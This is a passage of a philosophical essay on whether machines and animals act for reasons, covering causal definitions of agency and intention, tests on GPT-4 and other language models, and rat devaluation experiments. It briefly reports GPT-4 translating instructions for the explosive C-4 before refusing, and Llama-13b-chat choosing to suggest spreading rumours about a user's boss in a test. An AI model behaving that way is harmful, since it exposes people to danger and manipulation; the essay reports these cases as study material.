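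Kenton and colleagues make the definition precise with causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first affects the second. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Its choice affects where it ends up, which affects whether it gets some cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

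An ordinary graph of this situation shows that the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but not that the mouse chooses as it does because of the cheese. To show this, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a "mechanism variable", which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for its reward is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. They draw an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy if moving the cheese would change the policy.

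If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving right and finding it there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or by slipping left and finding it there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its chance of getting the cheese is therefore 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. The table shows how these chances change with the ice and the cheese.

| Chance of moving as it chooses | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
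|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and is aware of these changes will choose left in both the second and third cases. In the third, the ice usually carries the mouse to the side opposite the one it chose, so a mouse that always chose the side where the cheese usually is would choose wrongly. It would be responding to where the cheese is, but not to how its choice affects its chance of reaching the cheese.

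The changes have to last long enough for the mouse to discover them. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has made its choice, the mouse will go the wrong way, but this is no evidence against its agency. So Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice many times under the new conditions and observing its policy once it has finished learning.

### Recovering decisions and goals

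We assumed from the start that the mouse was making a decision and wanted cheese. Kenton and colleagues present algorithms that infer decisions and goals from experiments. The first step is to hold every variable fixed except two, change one, and see whether the other changes. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. Repeating this for every pair produces the whole graph, including the arrows between mechanisms.

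The algorithm then has to separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If we arrange things so that the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese. The model contains nothing that the cheese leads to, so the algorithm labels the cheese as the goal.

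A causal test also has to check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved. A wooden door, by contrast, swells in a damp climate and so keeps out more of the damp air. It would swell just as much if swelling did nothing to keep the air out, so it doesn't swell because swelling is useful.

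Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds all the decisions and goals, and no false ones, given five assumptions:

- Agents always choose the policy with the highest expected payoff, taking into account what other agents do.
- When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
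- Experimenters can change any mechanism as they like, in a way that agents can respond to.
- Each agent's decisions affect its own goals, and no two agents share a goal.

The last assumption excludes some ordinary situations. If a robot helps a person and both have the same goal, the algorithm counts them as one agent. If one agent's choice affects only another agent's payoff, the algorithm may not identify that choice as a decision. But the first assumption matters more for a general account of agency, because hardly anyone meets it. Omar is still an agent when he goes to the game even though he ought to rest for his exam. Kenton and colleagues show that the algorithm will also find decisions under weaker conditions, but it may then label some things as decisions that aren't.

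The experiments also can't show whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it unless we assume that the agent chooses well. A mouse that hated cheese and always avoided it would adapt to the same changes as a mouse that loved it, so the algorithm would draw the same graph for both. We can tell them apart by which way they go, but only if we assume that they are trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem about people who might be pursuing the opposite of their apparent goals.

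Some restriction on goals is also needed. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define an agent as something that responds rationally to its goals, and point out that anything meets this definition if we say it doesn't care what happens. If nothing matters to the rock, staying the same size is as good a policy as any. So they call something a "non-trivial" agent only if it would follow different policies in two different situations, which excludes the rock because it has only one policy.

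The algorithm's output also depends on which variables we include in the model and how detailed the model is. If we leave out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. The effect of detail shows up in a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses the actions that a "critic" rates most highly, while the critic tries to predict the reward that each action will bring. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents, neither of which pursues the reward, while a coarser graph contains a single agent that does. Kenton and colleagues thought both graphs were accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues have since given a formal condition under which the coarser graph faithfully represents the finer one.

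This kind of relativity isn't very worrying. A description of a football match can mention two teams or twenty-two players, and both descriptions can be true. But it does mean that we have to say what we take something's possible actions and effects to be before we can ask whether it is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that included only the sprinkler and the grass, but he could still walk around his garden.

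### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone changes a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because this larger system would have adapted.

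They reach the same conclusion about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the policy stops changing, it won't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. Retraining it in the new conditions would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the policy by itself usually isn't.

One might object that when we include the designers, the thermostat does none of the adapting. Suppose a plumber chose the rock because it fit the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, he would have chosen a bigger rock, so the plumber and the rock together meet the definition. But they meet it only because the plumber is an agent.

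Kenton and colleagues can accept this, since they don't say that the thermostat is an agent. They say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, which is useful for predicting what a machine will do. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly assesses intent at the level of design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. This seems a reasonable way to decide what to hold designers responsible for. But the reason is the designers', and it doesn't follow that the algorithm itself has a reason.

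The creation process is harder to set aside when it doesn't involve another agent. MacDermott and colleagues follow Dennett in distinguishing adaptation by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. If a jumping spider's stalking were entirely innate, the spider would keep stalking in the same way even if this began to scare off its prey, though its species might eventually change. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, such a spider would not be an agent by itself. But the definition doesn't capture the difference between the spider walking and a boy pulling its legs with strings.

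Butlin's account makes agency depend on how a system came to behave as it does, so it would treat trained policies differently from Kenton and colleagues' account. A robot that learned by trial and error which doors to open still meets Butlin's condition after someone switches off its learning, because its history hasn't changed. For Kenton and colleagues, it is no longer an agent once it can't adapt. One objection to Butlin's view is that the robot would go on opening the doors forever even if they stopped leading anywhere, which doesn't look much like responding to reasons. An objection to Kenton and colleagues' view is that a person who had just lost the ability to learn new habits would still be acting when she made her usual breakfast.

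Whether something adapts its policy or follows a single, more complicated one depends on which facts we count as observations. Consider a woman who can't form new memories. Putting her on the ice a hundred times would teach her nothing, but if you told her that the cheese had moved, she would go the other way at once. Language models are often like her, since they can respond to new information in a prompt without further training. We could say that their policy stays the same and only their observations change, but we could say the same of a mouse that sees where the cheese is, if its policy is always to go to the side that gives it the best chance. To decide whether something responds to reasons, we should check whether its behaviour changes appropriately when it learns that its actions have different effects.

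This standard is still quite low. An engineer could build a thermostat that tried the heater both ways and kept whichever setting brought the room closer to 20 degrees. It would adapt to a reversed heater, so it would count as an agent. Someone who finds this hard to accept could treat adaptation as a matter of degree, as MacDermott and colleagues do. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many changes in its surroundings and its goals. The improved thermostat would score well for a reversed heater and fail at nearly everything else. MacDermott and colleagues also put an ordinary thermostat on the scale, below a fish, whereas Kenton and colleagues exclude it.

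### What it takes to be aware

The definition does not seem to require beliefs, but Kenton and colleagues say the firm and the mouse adapt only if they are "aware" of the change. If being aware means having a true belief, we need to know what it is for a mouse to have beliefs before we can test whether it is an agent.

They answer that the mouse could become aware by learning from repeated trials. This describes what the experimenters have to do, but not anything about the mouse's mind. Some systems learn this way without any model of the world, by repeating actions that have led to reward. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to them a definition of intent by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. According to Duff, someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of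 this belief. The paper argues that such a system could meet these conditions without planning, but acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. A system with no model doesn't know whether its action can bring about the outcome from its current state.

We can run the experiment by letting the system learn from trials, but we still need a general account of what counts as making something aware. If an engineer rewires the thermostat after someone has reversed the heater, its behaviour will change in the right way, but it would be odd to say that she had informed the thermostat about the heater. She has given it a new rule, whereas the mouse gets evidence and arrives at a new rule itself. We can draw this distinction without mentioning beliefs, but we have to look at how the system changes as well as whether its new behaviour suits the situation.

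A failure to adapt is also hard to interpret. A man who drives to a supermarket that closed yesterday may not have heard the news. Before we conclude that something isn't an agent, we have to know that it had a fair chance to find out what had changed. With an unfamiliar animal or machine, this may require some idea of what it can perceive and remember. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore compares a language model's moves in a grid with the best possible moves, and also examines the model's internal activity for information about the grid's layout and the distance to the goal. If this information were missing, a bad move might come from ignorance rather than indifference to the goal.

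### Which outcomes an agent intends

With Kenton and colleagues' test, we can learn that a system adapts to consequences and which goal it serves, but not which consequences of a particular action the agent was aiming at. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act* to identify those consequences. Suppose the outcome would have happened even if the agent had acted differently. Under the first version of their definition, the agent intended the outcome if some other action would then have been just as good for it.

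In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £10,000 and the garage is worth £4,000 to him, so he gains £6,000 by burning it. If he could get the insurance money without a fire, he would gain £10,000 by leaving the garage alone, so by their definition he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain nothing by leaving the garage alone and would still prefer to burn it. He therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he may well be to blame for it.

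Means also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans first. It could skip that step if the beans were already in the machine, so getting the beans is one of the outcomes it intends.

People often do things for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. The donation also signs her up to a newsletter. Suppose the donation costs her 10 points and each of the three benefits is worth 6. By donating she gains 18 − 10 = 8. If she could get one benefit without donating, she would still donate, because keeping her money would gain her only 6. So no single benefit passes the first test.

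Ward and colleagues solve this by considering sets of outcomes. If Alice could get two of the benefits without donating, she would gain 12 by keeping her money, which is more than 8. Each benefit belongs to a pair like this, so she intends all three. They also require that the set contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes the newsletter. Adding the newsletter to a pair of benefits doesn't change whether she would rather keep her money, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

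In the full definition, the agent follows one policy, π, and could have followed another, π̂. It intends the outcomes in a set Y if Y is a smallest set for which

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed as it would be under π.

The inequality holds for Bob's insurance (6,000 ≤ 10,000) but not for Alice's car (6,000 ≤ 0). Under this definition, an agent can also intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. Suppose a video app shows someone addictive films to keep her watching, but she sometimes falls asleep with the app on, which the app counts as watching. The app intends her to watch when its choice of film affects whether she watches, but not when she would have been asleep in front of it anyway.

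These tests depend on how the agent sees the situation. In Frankfurt's example, Jones acts as he wants to, unaware that Black would have ensured the same outcome whatever Jones chose. If we include Black in the causal model, nothing Jones does can change the outcome, so the test implies that he didn't intend it. We get the right answer, that he did intend it, only if we leave Black out, because Jones doesn't know about him.

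For systems whose beliefs we can't examine, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition. A system intends an outcome if it would change its policy when that outcome was guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree as long as the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever changes we make, and never changes policy unless it gains by doing so. But such an agent is never misinformed about anything that matters to its choice, whereas Sam drank petrol because he mistook it for gin and tonic. So although the behavioural definition doesn't mention beliefs, it is reliable only for agents whose beliefs are good enough for them to choose well.

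### Trying the test on machines

Ward and colleagues first discuss agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. The experiments are other researchers' work, which Ward and colleagues reinterpret. One agent had trained on levels with the coin always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. Another agent had trained with the coin in many different places, and it stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. According to Ward and colleagues, the second agent intended to get the coin and the first didn't. They acknowledge that a complete test would also have to check combinations of outcomes, as in Alice's case, and that this isn't feasible in practice.

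Ward and colleagues then tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was already on the way, it said he should chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. In another conversation, they gave GPT-4 the goal of getting the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple". They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the first user to seek help and the second to say "banana".

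These are single conversations, so they don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaved in this way. The test can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied simply, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. Alternatively, mentioning C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, and nearly any change in wording can have effects we didn't intend.

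Later the same year, in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the definition into multiple-choice tests that measured how consistently models adapted. In the first version of one question, a user has a headache, and a helpful answer is to suggest a painkiller. In the second version, the user has already taken one. A model scores a point only if it gives helpful but different answers to the two versions. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in every family tested, and GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Mistral and Llama models of the time scored almost perfectly.

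A second test asked whether models intended to do unethical things in order to reach a goal. For example, a model had to help a user get a better job when the only suitable one was his boss's, and could suggest spreading rumours about the boss. A second version of the scenario removed this restriction. Several models scored about 0.25, which is what random answers would score. Llama-13b-chat scored lowest because it typically chose the unethical option in both versions. Since it didn't adapt, by this test it didn't suggest spreading rumours *in order to* get the user the job, much as Radio Man doesn't turn on radios in order to hear anything.

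Researchers have designed more recent tests to rule out the possibility that a model is just reacting to a change in wording. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, measures whether a model's action changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Jia gave six models 300 software problems and used this measure to predict which attempts would include the right file among the top three suggestions without breaking any rules. Adding it to the other measures raised predictive accuracy from 0.873 to 0.935, on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adapting to the right facts is therefore associated with doing the task well, as we would expect if it were a sign of responding to reasons.

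When a single episode doesn't provide enough evidence, we can look at similar ones. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calculates one score for intention and another for agency. If the agency score is too low or the intention score is inconclusive, it generates nearby scenarios and scores those too. We did something similar with the poisoner when we asked what he would do with the next dose if Charles's pain went away.

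### Which reason it was

These tests capture the difference between responding to a fact that is a reason and responding to it because it is a reason. Tom would stop pouring away sour-smelling milk if he learned that it was harmless, but Ines wouldn't. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues change only what an action achieves. Something that adapts to many such changes is responsive to reasons, at least relative to its goals.

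These tests also give the right answer about Priya, who cycles to work because her car is at the garage. If someone offered her a lift, she would stop cycling. If she could be sure of losing weight without cycling, she would still cycle, because she would still have to get to work. So she intends to get to work, and doesn't intend to lose weight by cycling.

The man who poisons Charles is a harder case. He wants both to spare Charles pain and to get him out of the way. Suppose each outcome is worth 10 points to him and the risk of prison subtracts 5, so he gains 15 by poisoning Charles. If only one outcome were guaranteed without the poison, he would gain 10 by doing nothing, so he would still prefer to poison Charles. If both were guaranteed, he would gain 20 by doing nothing and would prefer that. On Ward and colleagues' definition, he therefore intends both. Davidson, however, thought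 that only one of the motives might be moving him. We could represent this by giving the other motive no points, but we would first have to know which one moved him, which is what we wanted to find out.

Deviant causes can also mislead the behavioural test. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and gets so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. This explanation doesn't cover the climber, who knows who is on his rope. If he had known from the start that the other man would fall anyway, he might never have thought of letting go, and his hands wouldn't have shaken. He would then have held on because the outcome was guaranteed, which looks like intention. If he had found out only after his hands began to shake, they would still have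 opened. The result depends on when he finds out, which the definition alone doesn't specify. Opening his hands wasn't a decision, but the definition starts from decisions and doesn't explain what makes something a decision.

Repeated trials also give direct evidence about an agent's policy, but not about a particular action. Leila may have a policy of leaving her umbrella at home if it wouldn't keep her dry, and still have picked it up this morning out of habit. To find out why she picked it up, we would need to intervene on what was going on in her at the time.

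Researchers can run a similar test on language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted part of a model's written reasoning about one decision into a different decision, for which the model had chosen another action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the action that matched the inserted reasoning a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and its original choice only about 0.13 to 0.17. The reasoning text therefore influenced what the model did, rather than just accompanying it, but the considerations the model followed came from a different situation. Similarly, a person who shopped from someone else's list, believing it was her own, would still be acting for a reason, but not one based on what she needed.

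## Whether an agent must understand its reasons as reasons

A woman who buys butter because it is on her shopping list could tell you what she is doing and why, but a cat waiting beside a mousehole couldn't. Causal tests treat the two alike, since they depend only on whether a thing would change what it does if its actions had different effects. Many philosophers think these tests leave out the most important part of acting for a reason, which is that the agent sees something as counting in favour of what she does.

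If an agent must understand its reasons as reasons to act for them, far fewer things act for reasons than the tests suggest. It could still be true that agents respond to reasons, because responding to a reason may require less than acting for one. The claim about explanation would be harder to defend, because the mouse under the cupboard might best explain why the cat goes round to the other side, given what the cat knows and wants, and still not be the cat's reason.

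### Stepping back from an impulse

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) gives the best-known argument that an agent must understand its reasons as reasons. She begins with people's ability to notice and question their own urges. Suppose a woman is angry with a colleague in a meeting and feels like walking out. Once she notices the urge and asks herself whether to act on it, having the urge isn't enough to settle the question. She has to decide whether what her colleague did is a reason to leave. If she decides that it is and leaves, she has governed herself, which she would not have done if she had simply walked out in anger.

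On Korsgaard's view, a consideration becomes someone's reason when she questions it and still endorses it. Cats can't question their urges, so they don't have reasons in this sense. But in *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard holds that animals are still agents, because they act, and that instincts play the role in their actions that principles play in ours.

The argument works well for a creature that already asks whether to act on its urges, since it needs some way to answer. It is less clear what follows for a creature that never asks. Such a creature might still act for reasons, much as a child can tell the time by a watch without ever wondering whether the watch is right.

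People also act for reasons without questioning anything. If you step into the road, hear a horn and jump back, you jump because a car is coming, and you do it before you have time to examine your urge to jump. Korsgaard can answer that you are still the kind of creature that can examine its urges. But this ability played no part in your jump, so it is hard to see why you jumped for a reason and a fox that jumped back from the same car did not. The ability seems to matter more to whether we can ask you to answer for what you do.

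### Taking something as a reason

A milder version of the view drops the questioning but keeps the idea that an agent takes something as a reason. Schlosser reaches it in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* by rejecting two simpler accounts. The first is Davidson's, which explains acting for a reason in terms of desires and beliefs. Schlosser objects that someone can have a suitable desire and belief and still see nothing good in what he does. A willing addict may take a drug just because he wants it, without thinking there is any good reason to. In the second account, people's reasons are whatever they weigh in conscious deliberation. This leaves out most of what people do for reasons, such as jumping into a river to save a drowning child when there is no time to deliberate.

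Taking something as a reason does not require the explicit thought "this is a reason," because people usually reason with reasons rather than about them. T. M. Scanlon requires a belief formed by reflecting on whether the consideration really is a reason. Schlosser thinks this is still too demanding, since children, and adults in unfamiliar situations, take things as reasons without ever having reflected on them.

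But an agent doesn't act in the light of a consideration just because it keeps coming to mind. Schlosser imagines George, who sometimes has racist thoughts while deciding what to do and always dismisses them. George might even assent to some racist claims if someone put them to him, because he picked them up as a child, but he still doesn't act in the light of them. Schlosser suggests that George lacks any tendency to *offer* these thoughts as a justification for doing something.

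This suggestion comes from Anscombe's question "Why?", and it leads to five conditions. If Leila takes the coming rain as a reason to bring her umbrella, then:

- She takes it to be the case that rain is coming.
- This disposes her to bring the umbrella.
- She is aware that it does.
- She is disposed to offer the rain as a justification, whether to other people or to herself.
- Her disposition to offer it causes the rain to move her, and does so in the right way.

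Leila does not need to have judged that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. She may have picked up the disposition by imitating her parents. Schlosser also allows that a man who locks his front door out of habit, without thinking, does so for a reason, as long as his readiness to explain why people lock their doors helps to explain his habit.

The last condition is the hardest to accept. We would normally say that Leila mentions the rain *because* it led her to act, whereas Schlosser requires her readiness to mention it to come first. That order may be right for a boy whose parents taught him to lock the door and told him about burglars at the same time. It is less plausible for simpler actions. A toddler runs indoors from a downpour before she can say why, and it would be odd if she began to run in for a reason only once she could say "because it's raining".

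### The price of the undemanding view

Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, sets out the reasoning behind demanding views so that he can resist it:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must respond to the consideration *as* a reason. She must respond to its force as a justification.
2. An agent can respond to that force only by representing the consideration as a reason.
3. Therefore, an agent acts for a reason only if she represents it as a reason.

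The example of a man with an extreme fear of fire shows why someone might accept the first step. When the alarm goes off, he panics and runs for the exit. The alarm is a reason to leave, and he leaves because of it, but in his panic he doesn't register that it counts in favour of leaving. He is like Ines, who pours away sour milk out of disgust.

Silverstein thinks the conclusion is false. People often act against their own judgement of what they should do. They can also go on deliberating after they have settled what they have most reason to do. Omar, for example, might know that he should rest before his exam and still be deciding whether to go to the game. So at least one of the premises must be wrong.

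Kieran Setiya denies that agents must respond to the justifying force of reasons. He imagines a man who runs out of his burning house and leaves his family inside. When challenged, the man agrees that the danger was no reason to flee, given that his family needed him, but says that it was the reason for which he fled. Setiya holds that agency requires the capacity to know why you are acting, but not the separate capacity to judge whether your action is justified.

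Silverstein objects that, on Setiya's view, there could be agents who act for reasons but who can't sensibly be criticised for acting for bad ones. He finds such agents hard to imagine, and points out that every creature we know to act for reasons is open to this criticism. Setiya can explain part of the connection between acting for reasons and being open to criticism, because nobody can stop herself from acting on bad reasons unless she knows what her reasons are. But this doesn't explain why everyone who knows her reasons can also judge them.

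But cats may be the agents that Silverstein finds hard to imagine. If a cat goes round the cupboard for the reason that the mouse is there, it acts for reasons, yet nobody would criticise it for acting for bad ones. Silverstein could reply that cats don't act for reasons in the full sense. But then the two capacities would always occur together partly because of how he defines acting for a reason.

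The philosopher David Velleman accepts that agents respond to justifying force but denies that they have to think of it as justifying force. Someone who waves at Clark Kent waves at Superman, even if she has never heard of Superman. In the same way, an agent might respond to a consideration's justifying force under some other description. Velleman proposes that she responds to it as the consideration's power to make the action intelligible to her.

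Silverstein points out that waving at Clark Kent is waving at Superman only because they are the same person. If Superman just stood behind Clark Kent all the time, someone waving at Clark Kent would not be waving at Superman. Likewise, an agent who responds to some feature of a consideration responds to its justifying force only if the feature is that force, and does not just accompany it. Velleman therefore needs a reductive account of reasons, on which counting in favour of an action is identical to some property we can describe without words like "ought" or "justify", but he has disowned the project of giving one.

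According to Silverstein, then, these three claims can't all be true:

- People sometimes act for a reason without representing it as a justification.
- To act for a reason, one must respond to its justifying force, or what appears to be its force.
- We can't reduce justifying force to anything describable in non-normative terms.

Some philosophers try to avoid the choice by saying that a reason's force can move us directly, without our representing it under any description. Silverstein answers that this can't explain how people act for bad reasons, which have no force to move anyone. He leans toward giving up the third claim, and has defended a reductive account elsewhere.

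The undemanding view, that an agent can respond to reasons without understanding them as reasons, is easy to defend for reasons relative to a goal, which are the ones the necessity claim needs. These reasons are easy to reduce to non-normative facts. Suppose a cat is after a mouse. For the mouse's position to count in favour of going round the cupboard is just for it to help explain why going round would make a catch more likely. A cat whose movements depend on what will get it the mouse is responding to exactly that, without any idea of a reason. The view is not as easy to defend for reasons in general, because whether all normative reasons can be reduced is one of the most disputed questions in metaethics.

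### Rats that stopped pressing

Experimenters can test whether an animal's behaviour depends on what its actions will get it. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while a second kind arrived whatever the rats did. Then the experimenters took the lever away and gave some rats the pellets they had earned by pressing and others the free ones. They followed the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and repeated this until each rat had developed an aversion to the pellets it was given. Finally the rats got the lever back, but pressing it now produced nothing.

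The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed the lever less than the rats that had come to dislike the free ones. General queasiness can't explain the difference, because rats in both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for a food they used to eat in that box. The rats also couldn't have learned to press less by getting a pellet they now disliked, because no pellets came when they pressed. They must have combined what they had learned at the lever, that pressing brought this kind of pellet, with what they had learned away from it, that these pellets were now disgusting.

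Butterfill's rat, which had also been ill, pressed as hard as ever until it tasted the sugar again. The usual explanation for the difference is that a rat learns it no longer likes a food only by tasting it again after the illness. Adams and Dickinson's rats could learn this because they tasted the pellets several times while the aversion was developing.

In a further study, Adams (1982) varied how much training the rats received. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once they had an aversion to the pellets. Rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats with no aversion, although they too had learned to dislike the food. The standard interpretation is that long training turns an action into a habit, so that the sight of the lever triggers pressing regardless of the outcome. The effect may not be general, since de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce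 it in people and failed. But if the interpretation is right, a rat may press the lever for the sake of food early in training and merely out of habit later.

Heyes and Dickinson (1990), in "The Intentionality of Animal Action", proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. The desire criterion requires the behaviour to change when its outcome becomes more or less attractive. The belief criterion requires the behaviour to change when it stops producing that outcome.

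Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. Wayne Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it and came towards them when they ran the other way. The only way to eat was to run away from the food, but the chicks kept chasing it. Their running depended on where the food was, not on whether running brought them closer to it. The mouse on ice would make the same mistake if it always chose the side where the cheese was.

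A rat whose pressing meets both criteria seems to have something like a belief that pressing brings pellets and a desire for pellets. Davidson explains acting for a reason in terms of such beliefs and desires, though he thought that only creatures with language could have them. The rat may still lack the belief. Perhaps the lever reminds it of a pellet, and the thought of a disgusting pellet puts it off whatever it is doing. The results with devalued food fit this suggestion fairly well, which is why Heyes and Dickinson also wanted the belief criterion.

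No experiment of this kind could show that a rat takes the taste of the pellets to count in favour of pressing, because a rat that merely combined a belief with a desire would press just as often. Korsgaard and Schlosser can therefore accept all the results. The experiments do show how much an animal can do without giving any sign of the abilities that their views require.

The overtrained rat also makes Schlosser's view look better in one respect. Suppose the man who always locks his front door is leaving for the last time before builders knock the house down. He may lock the door out of habit, but he can also catch himself, because he knows what locking it is for. The rat has a habit too, but nothing suggests that it could correct the habit by remembering what the habit was for. So the disposition to give a reason can affect what someone does, even when he acts without thinking.

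### Reasons an animal can have

Hans-Johann Glock's argument that animals act for reasons, in "Can Animals Act for Reasons?" (2009), depends on his view that reasons are facts and not mental states. Alvarez and Dancy share this view, which *Can affordances be reasons?* (2023) calls "factualism". Suppose a thirsty woman goes to the fridge. If her reason were a belief and a desire, it might seem that she had to know her own mind to act on it. If her reason is that there is a drink in the fridge, she only has to know about the fridge. A thirsty dog can similarly know that there is water in its bowl, even if it has no thoughts about its own thoughts. Glock also separates acting for a reason from being able to state or assess the reason, which a dog can't do.

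This removes an obstacle to crediting animals with reasons, but it doesn't explain how an animal must be related to a fact to act for that reason. The milk's smelling sour is a fact, and it moves Ines. To deny that she acts for a reason, Glock's view needs a condition like Hurley's, that the same perception can lead to different actions depending on the animal's goals.

Hurley adds an argument against the view that only creatures with concepts can have reasons of their own. Having concepts involves a certain generality. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary can also think that cats are cute. In "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003), Hurley argues that reasons for action don't have to apply as generally across contexts. In experiments by Sally Boysen, a chimpanzee called Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got that dish and Sheba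 got the one left, so she did better by pointing to the smaller amount. She kept pointing to the larger. But when Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had learned to read, Sheba pointed to the smaller number.

Hurley describes animals like Sheba as having "islands" of practical rationality. With the numerals, she acted on a reason that she couldn't act on when she could see the sweets.

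Sheba may have understood why the smaller number was the better choice, even though she didn't apply this to the sweets. People also act on a reason in one situation and fail to act on it in another. A man on a diet may order a salad from a menu at noon, then take the largest slice of cake an hour later when it is in front of him. We don't conclude that he ordered the salad for no reason. His failure with the cake shows that he can't always act on the reason, and the same may be true of Sheba.

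### Machines that look ahead

A robot's program and surroundings always explain its behaviour. Sandis calls these structuring and triggering causes, and points out that they are reasons *why* the robot does what it does. It is a further question whether robots can also act in light of considerations that they take to favour their actions. He thinks this question matters because, if machines make important decisions for us, we would want them to do so for reasons.

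The structuring and triggering causes of the robot's behaviour don't rule out an explanation by its own reasons, since people's actions have such causes too. Leila's upbringing helps to explain why forecasts affect her as they do, and hearing this morning's forecast set off her search for the umbrella, but she still took it because rain was coming. To tell whether the robot's own reasons explain its behaviour, we have to look at what goes on between the causes and the behaviour.

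In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that we may reasonably say some machines that learn from rewards act for reasons. These are "model-based" systems, which store what each action leads to and, separately, how good each outcome is. They choose actions by looking ahead and combining the two. "Model-free" systems store only a running estimate of how well each action has worked in each situation.

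A robot gets 10 points for opening an inner door behind an outer door, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. After long training, its estimates settle at 10 for the inner door and 9 for the outer one. Now suppose the robot learns, without opening either door, that opening the inner door will lose it 5 points instead of earning it 10.

If the robot is model-based, it works out that it would do best to stop at the inner door and get nothing. The outer door is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the robot has nothing to gain by going through it. If the robot is model-free, its estimate for the outer door is still 9, so it goes through and opens the inner door. Its estimate for the inner door turns out to be 15 points too high. Correcting half the error lowers that estimate from 10 to 2.5, but the estimate for the outer door is still 9, so the robot will set off again. It has to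 go through the doors several times before it gives up.

In this version of the rats' test, the model-based robot behaves like a rat that has been trained briefly, and the model-free robot behaves like a rat that has been trained for a long time. The comparison has limits. Collins and Cockburn warn that researchers who too confidently match these two kinds of algorithm to systems in the brain risk distorting their own questions.

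Butlin argues that a model-based system represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on the basis of those facts. If there is a prize behind the inner door, one such fact is that the outer door leads to the inner one.

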